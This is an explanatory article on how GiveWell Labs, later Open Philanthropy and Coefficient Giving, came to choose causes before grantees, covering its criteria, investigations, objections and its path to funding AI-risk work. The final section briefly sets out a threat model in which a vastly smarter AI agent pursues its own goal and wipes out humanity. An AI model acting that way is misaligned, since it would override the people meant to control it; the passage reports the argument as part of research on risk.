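# Strategic cause selection: GiveWell Labs' method of choosing causes before grantees

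## Why GiveWell Labs began to choose causes instead of charities

Strategic cause selection means comparing the problems a philanthropist could work on and choosing among them before looking for people and organisations to fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, described it on GiveWell's blog in 2012 and 2013. He was writing about GiveWell Labs, a research arm that GiveWell opened in 2011 and that has since become a separate grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. A cause is a field of work such as American education or global health and nutrition. Strategic cause selection uses research to choose between causes, a choice most donors make based on personal attachment.

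GiveWell first compared charities, then projects. It turned to choosing causes after it ran short of suitable charities and its search for unfunded projects found very little.

### Proven charities, 2007 to 2011

In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) called GiveWell's early method "passive" because GiveWell looked for the best existing organisations and supported them with no strings attached. It also wanted proven results, meaning empirical evidence that gave a donor reasonable confidence of changing lives at a good rate per dollar. Charities also needed room for more funding, meaning that they could use additional money well.

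In its first year GiveWell invited applications from a wide variety of non-profits and asked each to make its case. Much of the convincing evidence concerned interventions, such as handing out insecticide-treated bednets, and few charities had in-house data that added much to it. So in 2008 and 2009 GiveWell reviewed the research on aid, listed priority programmes and looked for charities that ran them. By 2012 Karnofsky thought this search was nearly exhausted. Strong, generalisable evidence existed for only a small set of interventions, concentrated in global health and nutrition. Governments often deliver these with a few large partners, which leaves little room for small specialised charities. GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon.

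Many charities also lacked a fixed agenda for a donor to support. When GiveWell asked what a charity would do with more unrestricted money, the charity often named several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred. Karnofsky had expected charities to work more like businesses, which settle on a strategy and then seek investors. He came to believe that funders set much of the agenda, and that little corrects them when they set it badly, because a funder, unlike a company, doesn't eventually have to win customers and faces only the consequences it imposes on itself.

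### From charity to project

GiveWell had already begun to loosen its method. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) describes a new arm that was open to any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector, and would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance, so GiveWell could pick one project inside a large organisation and pay for all of it. It could not do this with its ordinary recommendations, because they went to many individual donors. GiveWell could not tell a charity beforehand whether $1,000 or $1 million would follow, and it had to favour charities that could use any amount. Donors who give more than $1 million a year generally want to fund whole projects, as Karnofsky (2011) noted in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, and until then GiveWell had little to offer them.

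A month later, Karnofsky (2011) listed in *GiveWell Labs* what a good project should have: upside, a high likelihood of success, accountability, people GiveWell had confidence in, and room for more funding. None of these criteria concerned the project's field.

Karnofsky wrote in September 2011 that the choice of sector could be the "dominant determinant" of how effective a donor's giving would be, and he took this as a reason for a newcomer not to guess at a sector and stick with it. Eight months later, the same premise supported a different plan, to study the sectors before choosing. In 2011 he also hoped for "low-touch" funding, in which GiveWell would find people who had ideas but no money and would need less expertise in their fields. In its plan for the new process, GiveWell stated a similar preference for funding other people's ideas and said it would check that preference against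 the history of philanthropy.

### The working hypothesis of May 2012

The history was hard to find, and Karnofsky (2012), in *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, relied on a single casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900. He judged 14 of them the most impressive. Nine of those 14 dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came later. He suggested that one reason was crowding. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009, and a foundation today would find few openings like the rural hospital programme that the Commonwealth Fund piloted in 1927. He often agreed that a foundation had picked an important and overlooked problem, but he rarely, if ever, saw a strategy within the field that looked especially clever or crucial to the success. He wrote that his "intuition" was that the choice of sector is a funder's most important choice.

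The casebook supports little more than an intuition. It included no failures to compare with the successes, so a reader cannot tell whether foundations in well-chosen sectors succeeded more often than others. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the lack of impressive tactics might reflect the casebook's choice of material.

A second study, Karnofsky's (2012) *What Large-Scale Philanthropy Focuses On Today*, examined what foundations were funding at the time. It sorted about $20 billion of grants from 2009 and 2010 into 33 categories. A volunteer and Good Ventures, a new foundation working with GiveWell, also reviewed the websites of the 100 largest independent US foundations, 82 of which gave enough information to use. Of those 82, 46 had a programme area for schools and preschools, 42 for poverty in the United States, and 30 for arts and culture. Together with higher education, conservation,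 health care, biomedical research, and climate and energy, these areas received about half of the money. Only seven foundations listed natural sciences outside biomedicine, four listed immigration, and one listed disease surveillance. GiveWell had chosen the categories to suit its own interests, grouping many kinds of help for the poor and separating whatever it found intriguing, which by itself would make some causes look rarer than others. The number of foundations working on a cause also doesn't measure what another dollar would achieve.

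Between these two studies, on 2 May 2012, GiveWell published *Strategic Cause Selection*. The post describes three steps that most large foundations follow. First, the foundation chooses broad programme areas. Its staff then talk to people in the field and write a strategy, which they use to identify grantees directly or invite applications. Finally, they work with the grantees and evaluate them. GiveWell had few objections to the second and third steps, provided that the staff listen well and keep an open mind. But it thought the first step comes almost entirely "from the heart", with the donor or the foundation's president picking areas they feel passionate about, without a systematic review.

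Some testimony supports this picture. GiveWell cited a conversation with Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation. Cari Tuna, who set up Good Ventures with her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recalled much the same in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She said most people advised the couple to focus on their passions, and that the advice "didn't get us very far".

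GiveWell's larger claim was that the choice of cause has the most room for improvement, because philanthropists question it least critically and because it probably accounts for most of the variation in how much good they do. GiveWell held this as a working hypothesis, and the post presents the point about variation as a guess. Testing that guess would require converting results from many causes into a common unit and comparing the spread between causes with the spread among grantees within each cause. Neither preparatory study attempted this. Coefficient Giving (2025) still calls the choice of causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and still presents this as its opinion.

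### Why the project gave way to the cause

The post of May 2012 ended with a provisional list of qualities that make a good cause, but GiveWell Labs had not yet decided to choose causes before charities. Its experience of asking for projects led it to do so. Karnofsky (2013), in *Challenges of Passive Funding*, described asking large charities and foundations for their best unfunded projects. GAVI, which finances vaccination in poor countries, and PATH, a global health non-profit, stressed their need for unrestricted money. Two nutrition organisations listed many possibilities in broad terms and asked which ones interested GiveWell. No charity had a detailed write-up ready, because charities develop these for a particular funder, usually with that funder's help. The Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, explained that it rarely had a specific project that was planned and ready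 to start but lacked funding. The Gates Foundation had been integral to creating many of its grantees, including GAVI.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder's declared interests help determine which projects people propose. A lack of "shovel-ready" projects is therefore poor evidence that a field has enough money, and a funder who waits for finished proposals will miss those that nobody has yet had a reason to write. So GiveWell Labs mostly stopped searching across all sectors at once and adopted strategic cause selection. Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder who can't rely on the stock of available projects to judge how much money a field could use needs another, perhaps rougher, way to tell underfunded causes from overfunded ones.

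On 30 May 2013, in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell made the cause its "fundamental unit of analysis". It defined a cause, roughly, as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them are likely to interact and evaluating them requires overlapping knowledge. This definition groups work by what an evaluator has to learn and whom they have to meet, without reference to moral importance. For example, GiveWell's extensive work on the evidence for bednets and on who pays for them left it better placed to judge a proposal for research on insecticide resistance.

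GiveWell argued for the change largely because a project is hard to judge in isolation. It found that its assessments in unfamiliar fields were "highly volatile", shifting rapidly with new information and settling only once it had a sense of the wider field, especially the other funders and what they would support. For example, Karnofsky reported that GiveWell at first believed a project funded jointly by Good Ventures and the Gates Foundation had a concrete funding gap, but later changed its view.

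GiveWell also thought that a commitment of several years to one cause might be appropriate, because a funder has to build relationships, find opportunities, try approaches and learn from the ones that fail. It added that nearly every major foundation organises its giving by cause. This point is in slight tension with the previous year's post, which had found that the same foundations were at their least thoughtful when choosing causes. GiveWell could consistently organise its giving by cause while rejecting the way foundations choose their causes, but their practice is weak evidence that organising by cause is right.

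### The Cochrane grant

GiveWell's own example was a small grant to the US Cochrane Center. The centre is part of the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that relies heavily on volunteers to review medical research and report what the studies on each treatment show and how far to trust them. GiveWell had long used these reviews. In April 2012 Kay Dickersin of the US Cochrane Center mentioned that the centre was struggling to attract unrestricted support. After a day's visit in May, GiveWell's staff feared that it might not keep even a minimal staff without interruption.

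The centre's work impressed GiveWell and Good Ventures, but they could not explain why nobody else was paying for it, and most of the investigation that followed concerned other funders. GiveWell's *US Cochrane Center (USCC) gets our first “quick grant” recommendation* describes six weeks spent looking for counterarguments. The two organisations sought the views of the Gates and Hewlett foundations, the Wellcome Trust, several US government agencies, the World Health Organization and leading researchers. They came to believe that the centre was "structurally underfunded", because major funders often focus on particular diseases and the centre needed money to train volunteers and support reviews, which fitted no funder's programme. In July 2012 Good Ventures gave it $100,000. Good Ventures' *US Cochrane Center* entry labels this a "learning grant", meant to teach the funder about an organisation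 or a cause.

GiveWell had thus surveyed a field, medical meta-research, to assess one organisation. Meta-research is the study of how research is done and how to improve it. The survey left GiveWell better prepared to judge funding opportunities in this field than in most others, and it chose the field for its first deeper investigation of a cause. However, the grant did not entirely lead GiveWell to the cause, because GiveWell had already named meta-research a priority before the visit.

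That declared interest also prompted a proposal from Steven Goodman, one of the researchers GiveWell consulted. He had mentioned the idea of a centre to study the quality of medical evidence, and offered to send a short proposal when he learned that GiveWell cared about the subject. GiveWell passed it to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which committed up to about $6 million to the resulting centre at Stanford, as Karnofsky (2014) recounted in *Meta-Research Innovation Center at Stanford (METRICS)*. In an earlier account, evidently of the same exchange, Karnofsky wrote that the professor had long wanted to write such a proposal but had known of no funder likely to want it.

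This is good evidence that a funder's stated interest can attract a project, though it is only one case, reported by a participant. Stuart Buck of the Arnold Foundation was certain that he would not have come across the initial proposal otherwise. Karnofsky acknowledged that the foundation might still have found and funded the centre eventually. Karnofsky had also offered a second example, but withdrew it when Buck pointed out that someone else had independently introduced Buck to the project's founder.

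By April 2014 GiveWell Labs had found more philanthropic interest in reproducible research and open science than it had first guessed, and it saw better causes to enter. It had suspended the investigation by the time Good Ventures gave the wider Cochrane Collaboration $300,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy, as GiveWell Labs was by then known, justified the grant mainly as "good citizenship" towards an organisation whose reviews GiveWell used.

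### Routes that do not start from a cause

GiveWell acknowledged in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* that a donor could give well without choosing a cause first. The donor could fund interventions with strong formal evidence in any field, as GiveWell had done for most of its history, but GiveWell argued that such interventions are rare and that searching for them leads back to global health and nutrition anyway. The donor could instead look for outstanding people. GiveWell thought this could be very effective for a funder who relies on deep knowledge of people in a personal network rather than deep knowledge of causes, but hard to do systematically and on a large scale. Ashoka, Echoing Green and other organisations were already trying, and Karnofsky doubted that GiveWell would add much. Finally, the donor could back organisations and individuals so prominent that other people's opinions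 make them fairly easy to assess, an approach the post doesn't argue against.

GiveWell continued to recommend charities with proven programmes after setting these routes aside for GiveWell Labs. Coefficient Giving is now one of the largest supporters of that work. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving's commitments with Good Ventures at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028.

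GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017) reported in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Tuna told Stanford PACS that other donors contributed more than $200 million in 2025.

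## How causes are compared, investigated and adopted

GiveWell had decided to choose causes first, so it needed a way to recognise promising ones before it knew what there was to fund. It started with a provisional list of four qualities in May 2012 and settled on three criteria within two years.

### From four qualities to three criteria

In 2012 GiveWell looked for causes with a large gap between the world as it is and a better one that somebody could describe. In global health, the better world is one where nearly everyone has enough food and cheap, effective medical care. Rich countries show that this is possible, whereas a world in which nobody dies of cancer may not be. GiveWell also looked for causes with too few "constituents" who could bring about the change without philanthropy. A donor should be able to explain why the people who need help can't buy it or win it through political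 pressure, and why local donors won't provide it.

The remaining two qualities concerned other funders. GiveWell preferred causes with few strong philanthropists, but it also wanted the philanthropists already working in a cause to be getting good results, since their success suggests there is room for more money. These preferences can conflict. GiveWell had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities. GiveWell thought this reasoning was only partly valid.

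By May 2013 GiveWell was looking for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". It no longer listed the track record of other funders as a criterion. A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky named the criteria importance, tractability and crowdedness. For work on government policy, importance meant how much people would benefit from a small, medium or large victory, tractability meant the prospects of winning one, and crowdedness meant how much of the existing advocacy had similar goals.

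GiveWell Labs rated causes in words. Karnofsky thought it could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, though he had limited confidence even in that. For tractability, he could identify causes with an unusual "window of opportunity" and causes stuck in a crowded stalemate, with everything else in between. Crowdedness was easier to research but harder to define, because a field might have plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work.

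The ratings were too coarse for adding them up to mean much, so Karnofsky looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and compared well on the other two with causes that stood out on the same one. He couldn't say which of the three criteria would be easiest to detect reliably, so he was willing to back a cause that stood out on any of them. He also described revising the criteria after reflecting on which causes seemed most promising overall. The criteria therefore partly summarise judgements GiveWell had already made, so their agreement with those judgements is not independent evidence that the judgements are right.

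### The change in weights

The criteria today are importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains how their weights have changed. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance, because it has found that very large problems can offer better opportunities than smaller, easier ones. It puts somewhat less weight on tractability, which it finds hard to assess over the medium term because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable in its fifth. It still prefers neglected causes but will work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

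Alexander Berger, who led GiveWell Labs' early investigations and now runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that importance and neglectedness had both gained weight relative to tractability. His example was Strep A, a bacterial infection that kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but receives around 100 times less money for vaccine research.

Coefficient Giving's main evidence about tractability is its early support for the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more housing and has since won major changes in New York and California. This is one success, and a fair test would also count the causes that looked intractable and stayed that way. It is also weak evidence for importance as a criterion, because zoning reform stood out for being neglected. In 2014, Karnofsky's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* listed it as a "green field", a cause of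 at least moderate importance where almost nobody was working.

### A formula for comparing causes

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, turned the three criteria into a calculation. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, developed with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the criteria become three ratios. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives them in a form close to this:

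good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. When they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by one more dollar. Tractability has a narrower meaning here than it had for GiveWell Labs. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours first scored tractability qualitatively, then redefined it as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to that problem.

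Coefficient Giving's figures for two diseases can illustrate the arithmetic, although it did not use them this way. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. An extra $8 million would therefore increase tuberculosis research funding by 1% and cancer research funding by 0.01%. If the two are equally tractable, meaning that the same percentage increase in funding solves the same share of each problem, the money would solve a 100 times larger share of the tuberculosis problem. Since that problem is one eighth the size, measured by deaths, the money would do 12.5 times as much good there as in cancer research. If tuberculosis is only one tenth as tractable as cancer, the advantage shrinks to 1.25 times.

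This is an illustration, not an estimate of what either field could do with the money. It counts every death equally and ignores spending on treatment. It also shows how far a ranking can depend on tractability, which 80,000 Hours considers typically the hardest factor to score. Giving tractability less weight makes sense if estimates of it are mostly noise, but a cause's true tractability still affects what a dollar achieves.

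80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, and adds up the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by four points or more, a factor of 100. Some of its scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

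GiveWell Labs made rough numerical estimates of importance, but Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that these estimates arguably added little to intuition. Numbers later became more prominent. Open Philanthropy's *Guidance* for outsiders proposing new causes recommends as a model a study that quantifies all three criteria.

### From a first look to a commitment

Investigations of every cause began by asking what the problem was, what could be done about it, and who else was working on it. Staff then had to decide how much research was enough to set priorities. The notes of GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013) record a proposal for "super shallow" studies of 10 to 12 hours, including two conversations with experts. Staff worried that so little work might make them more certain of their decisions without making those decisions any less arbitrary. They agreed that the most important step was to choose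 the right experts.

The published plan allowed about 20 hours for a shallow investigation, though the one on climate change took much longer. By March 2014 GiveWell had 19 shallow and two medium-depth investigations. Karnofsky acknowledged that it had picked subjects partly because they suited this kind of study. GiveWell was "learning how to learn" at that stage, so the early list is a poor guide to which causes it thought best.

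GiveWell intended a medium-depth investigation to take about three months. It hoped to hire contractors for these investigations, but reported in September 2013 that it had found none suitable. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator now reviews the literature, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes exploratory grants. The aim is to learn whether the field has enough opportunities above the organisation's "bar", the level of cost-effectiveness it requires of its grants.

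GiveWell began planning these trial grants in late 2013. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, proposed spending around $100,000 at a time on small organisations, academics or consultants, with much less vetting than GiveWell usually required. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, a fraction of 1% of what Good Ventures expected to give over its lifetime. GiveWell had more money than staff to investigate grants, so it could often learn with less staff time by funding someone and watching what happened. It would stop following a grant if it was learning too little from it. Karnofsky also expected that visible spending would attract proposals and potential staff.

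If a cause still looks good, Coefficient Giving opens a fund, hires a specialist to lead it and commits money for several years. This commitment helps it recruit and lets grantees make more ambitious plans. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, the organization will hold off on entering some areas if it can't find the right person. It later reviews each fund and may expand it, make it independent or close it, with support for grantees during the transition.

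Caution at each stage can delay funding. Lead poisoning causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, by Coefficient Giving's figures, and philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Berger says the delay is one of the organisation's largest regrets, because lead had seemed very promising in the initial investigations.

The process also failed in one large area, biological research. *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research* (Beckstead, 2017) describes how Open Philanthropy brainstormed about 40 areas of biology, selected about 15 for special consideration and began shallow investigations. Its advisers learned about the technical problems, but not which advances were realistic, how much money a field could absorb, or how much of the best work would happen anyway. The list of promising areas hardly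 changed. Open Philanthropy stopped trying to choose causes within biology and let scientific advisers look for outstanding grants across about a dozen areas.

Beckstead was pleased with what they found. He estimated that a grant to Target Malaria, a research project, might save a life for one-twentieth to one-fifth of the roughly $7,500 that GiveWell then estimated for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. His estimate was less robust than GiveWell's. He didn't know whether specialists in a couple of chosen fields would have done better. Open Philanthropy had followed its own method but learned too little from short investigations to choose between fields of science.

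### Judgement in the US policy list

In US policy, the investigations did lead to choices, but these followed only loosely from the ratings, as a public spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's priorities from around 2015 shows. The spreadsheet covers 24 causes, including the six below.

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Crowdedness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Moderate | Unusual window of opportunity | Moderate | Full-time focus area |
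| Treatment of animals in industrial agriculture | Depends heavily on value judgments | Highly uncertain | Low | Full-time focus area |
| Labor mobility | Very high | Appears low | Very low | Generalist priority |
| Land use reform | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Generalist priority |
| Macroeconomic stabilization policy | High | Highly uncertain | Low | Generalist priority |
| Climate change | High | Highly uncertain | High | Not currently prioritized |

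Labor mobility, meaning letting more people from poor countries work in rich ones, beats criminal justice reform on two of the three criteria. Karnofsky cited academic estimates that enough extra migration could create value on the order of half of world GDP. Even so, of the two causes, only criminal justice reform got a full-time specialist.

Part of the explanation is that criminal justice reform had a window of opportunity, as crime had fallen, prisons were straining state budgets, and conservatives had begun to support shorter sentences. But Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, gave most attention to the need for a specialist, which was not one of the three criteria. Criminal justice had many organisations to support and many state and local governments to influence. In labor mobility, so few people shared Open Philanthropy's priorities that Karnofsky couldn't envision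 enough valuable work to fill a full-time job.

Neglect made labor mobility attractive as a cause, but it also counted against hiring for it. This fits poorly with GiveWell's earlier view that a funder may have to commit to a cause before good projects appear. Open Philanthropy could reply that it remained open to grants in the field and had only declined to spend a full salary on looking for them.

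The ratings also depend on how broadly an analyst defines a cause. Labor mobility looks neglected as an anti-poverty cause, but Karnofsky noted that US immigration policy as a whole is heavily contested and well funded. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to score better than a broad one, and that a motivated person could exploit this.

The spreadsheet rates the tractability of 20 of the 24 causes "highly uncertain", so this criterion barely helped distinguish most causes from one another. The research behind the ratings was also uneven. Open Philanthropy's *Writeups for Nov. 10 meeting*, a set of 2014 briefings, mentions between 100 and 200 expert conversations on criminal justice and about 40 on labor mobility. The medium-depth investigation of farm animals began largely because one employee was interested in the subject, so personal attachment, which strategic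 cause selection was supposed to replace, could still influence what got studied.

### A longer list and fewer early commitments

At the start of 2014, Karnofsky wanted to commit to one to three causes in US policy and one to three in global catastrophic risks, which are dangers serious enough to worsen humanity's long-term future. Each commitment would probably involve a staff member for several years and $5–30 million a year.

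By March 2015 he had changed the plan. Open Philanthropy would keep a longer ranked list of causes and wait until a high-priority cause had a strong job candidate or an outstanding grant opportunity. It aimed to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet", a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more, within six months. If it missed that target, it would narrow the list.

Open Philanthropy had found that causes differed widely in how much they needed a specialist, so one standard commitment didn't suit them all. Its views also didn't match any familiar political platform, and it expected to find different allies on different issues, which was a reason to follow many causes at once. The change loosened the original order of choosing a cause and then looking for grantees. Open Philanthropy still used research to choose which causes to list, but the available people and projects now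 influenced which of them received substantial funding.

### Objections to the criteria

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours favours the criteria but thinks people often use them carelessly. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016), he warned against double counting. If nobody has worked on a problem, it may remain both large and easy to make progress on, so an analyst can end up rewarding neglect three times. He suggested rating each criterion while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how important a problem would be if nobody were doing anything about it. Karnofsky had met the same difficulty in 2014, noting that gaps in existing efforts are themselves a reason to expect progress.

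Wiblin also pointed out that the right measure of importance depends on what the donor is paying for. A donor testing a new way of giving cash to the poor should ask how many people it could eventually help, while one expanding an established programme should ask how poor its recipients are.

Other effective altruists have argued that the criteria are conceptually faulty. If tractability means how much of a problem a given sum will solve, then importance and tractability already give the value of a donation, and neglectedness adds nothing. The formula avoids this by defining tractability as how much of a problem is solved per percentage increase in resources, but anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the cost-effectiveness they were meant to help find. On this view, donors should estimate cost-effectiveness directly where they can. Britain's National Health Service will pay up to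 about £20,000 for one year of healthy life, while bednets could save a child's life for about $7,500. A donor can compare those figures without knowing the size of either problem or how much others spend on it, and without assuming that each extra dollar achieves less than the last.

This is a good reason to prefer direct estimates when the data exist, and 80,000 Hours agrees. But such data are scarce for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody has yet found an intervention that works, and these are largely the fields GiveWell Labs was set up to explore. An analyst may also find it easier to guess and check three quantities separately than to guess their product.

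A related complaint is that the criteria are used to rate problems, but donors pay for interventions. Other funders may have missed an excellent project in a crowded cause, and there may be nothing worth funding in a neglected one. It might be better to compare the most promising interventions from each cause. When a reader raised a similar point in 2013, Berger replied that GiveWell would probably miss some good opportunities in crowded causes because it was poorly placed to recognise them. He added that bednets were an outstanding opportunity in a field full of large funders.

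Coefficient Giving considers the criteria "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness, useful for deciding where to look. It then uses the medium-depth investigation to assess whether there are enough good grants to make in the cause. In its work on global health and wellbeing, Open Philanthropy also paired the criteria with a more direct test. Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) introduces a paper by Emily Oehlsen, who managed that work, on using the criteria alongside the principle of equalising marginal returns. This principle means moving money between fields until the last dollar does as much good in each.

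The reply is convincing for causes that reach the later stages, where a mistaken rating might be corrected. It is weaker for a cause that Coefficient Giving drops after 20 hours of research, because its staff might never examine the interventions that would have shown the rating was wrong.

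## How the method led to funding work on risks from advanced AI

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who later became part of effective altruism. He found the subject fascinating but thought it too far outside accepted opinion to act on. Nine years later he made it Open Philanthropy's largest commitment of senior staff time. He published a formal case for the decision and a personal history, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which differ somewhat on how the decision came about.

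### A promising field and a rejected charity

In May 2012 Open Philanthropy, then still GiveWell Labs, named global catastrophic risks as one of its first four priority causes, alongside global health and nutrition, scientific research and meta-research. GiveWell reasoned that hardly anyone has a good incentive to prepare for a global disaster, and that no interest group lobbies governments to do it. Of the 82 foundations in its survey, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. Climate change had moderate support, and none of the foundations worked on any other global catastrophic risk. GiveWell's main concern was that a funder could hardly tell whether a project had succeeded, because most of these disasters would probably not have happened even without the project.

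The charity most closely associated with AI risk was the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. The institute argued that within 20 to 100 years somebody might build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans, which would reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. It said this would essentially wipe out humanity unless the AI's makers had already worked out how to give it a "Friendly" goal. That same month, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, why GiveWell would not recommend the charity.

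He thought that even a goal checked by 100 of the best-qualified people would probably contain a mistake, and he put the chance of disaster from switching on a machine with that goal above 90%. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, similar to Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. The driver then decides whether to follow it. A much more intelligent program could likewise be a "tool" that reports which action scores highest, rather than an "agent" that takes that action. Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was so specific that any theory written for it in 2012 would most likely turn out to be irrelevant.

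Karnofsky was also worried about the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements or achievements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget. He rejected some supporters' reply that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation, calling it a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which a minuscule probability of an enormous payoff can justify almost any demand for money. He noted that the institute's leading figures also rejected the argument.

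Even so, he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising cause. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund reserved for that purpose and wait for better organisations. Under its older method, which assessed charities, GiveWell would probably have stopped considering the cause after a negative verdict on the institute.

### Third on the list

By June 2014 GiveWell had looked at most of the catastrophic risks it thought a philanthropist might work on. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger gave lower priority to natural disasters. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so the natural risk per period is probably lower than 10%. Berger acknowledged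 that this reasoning has a known weakness, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. However, estimates of the risk from asteroids also suggested that the natural risk is low. The same argument can't be made about new technologies, because they have no long record.

Berger's first choice was biosecurity, protection against pandemics and biological weapons. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but foundations gave very little. His second was research on solar geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), which received about $10 million a year worldwide. AI was third, and Berger guessed that GiveWell would spend less on it than on the other two, if GiveWell pursued it at all.

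Most AI researchers did not seem to see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and Berger was generally inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought it could be valuable to fund a rigorous assessment, even if it concluded that most AI researchers were right.

In a note of dissent added to Berger's post, Karnofsky said he saw AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", because the stakes could justify work that was unlikely to achieve anything. He wanted to know whether researchers were justifiably confident or had neglected something useful, and guessed the latter. He and Berger applied the same criteria to much the same evidence, but they differed over how far to trust the experts' lack of interest and how much weight to give to very large stakes.

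### What the experts' silence meant

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested or afraid of appearing unserious, without having concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

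In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that far surpasses human abilities. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. None of the researchers Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents to argue against the book. He was also learning about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its behaviour, and this made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

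He recorded his prediction about the book only afterwards. But his 2012 post shows that he already saw the lack of endorsements as a sign of hidden counterarguments, so he had good reason to change his mind when no counterarguments appeared.

GiveWell had paused its investigation of AI to wait for a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to humanity. After the conference, in early 2015, prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk committed $10 million to it. Open Philanthropy described the conference as a "major update". It still ranked biosecurity first, because that field had enough varied work to occupy a specialist. The AI field was small, and Open Philanthropy didn't know what would be left to fund after Musk's gift.

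Karnofsky did not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a shallow investigation published that August, treated the letter as a reason for concern whatever the signatories meant. If they believed that humans could lose control of advanced AI, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without considering the question, the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so. On this reasoning, the letter is weak evidence about the risk itself, since GiveWell would have drawn much the same conclusion in either case.

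The investigation had firmer evidence about money. MIRI's revenue in 2014 was about $1.2 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had an annual budget of about $1 million. Researchers had sent the Future of Life Institute more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total, about ten times Musk's gift. That demand made it less likely that Musk had already paid for everything worth doing, although the number of applications doesn't measure their quality. Open Philanthropy helped fund the programme, then hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, to survey the field.

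### The case made in May 2016

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the case for the cause under Open Philanthropy's three criteria. He based its importance mostly on "transformative AI", his term for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI might do this by taking over most paid work or greatly speeding up science.

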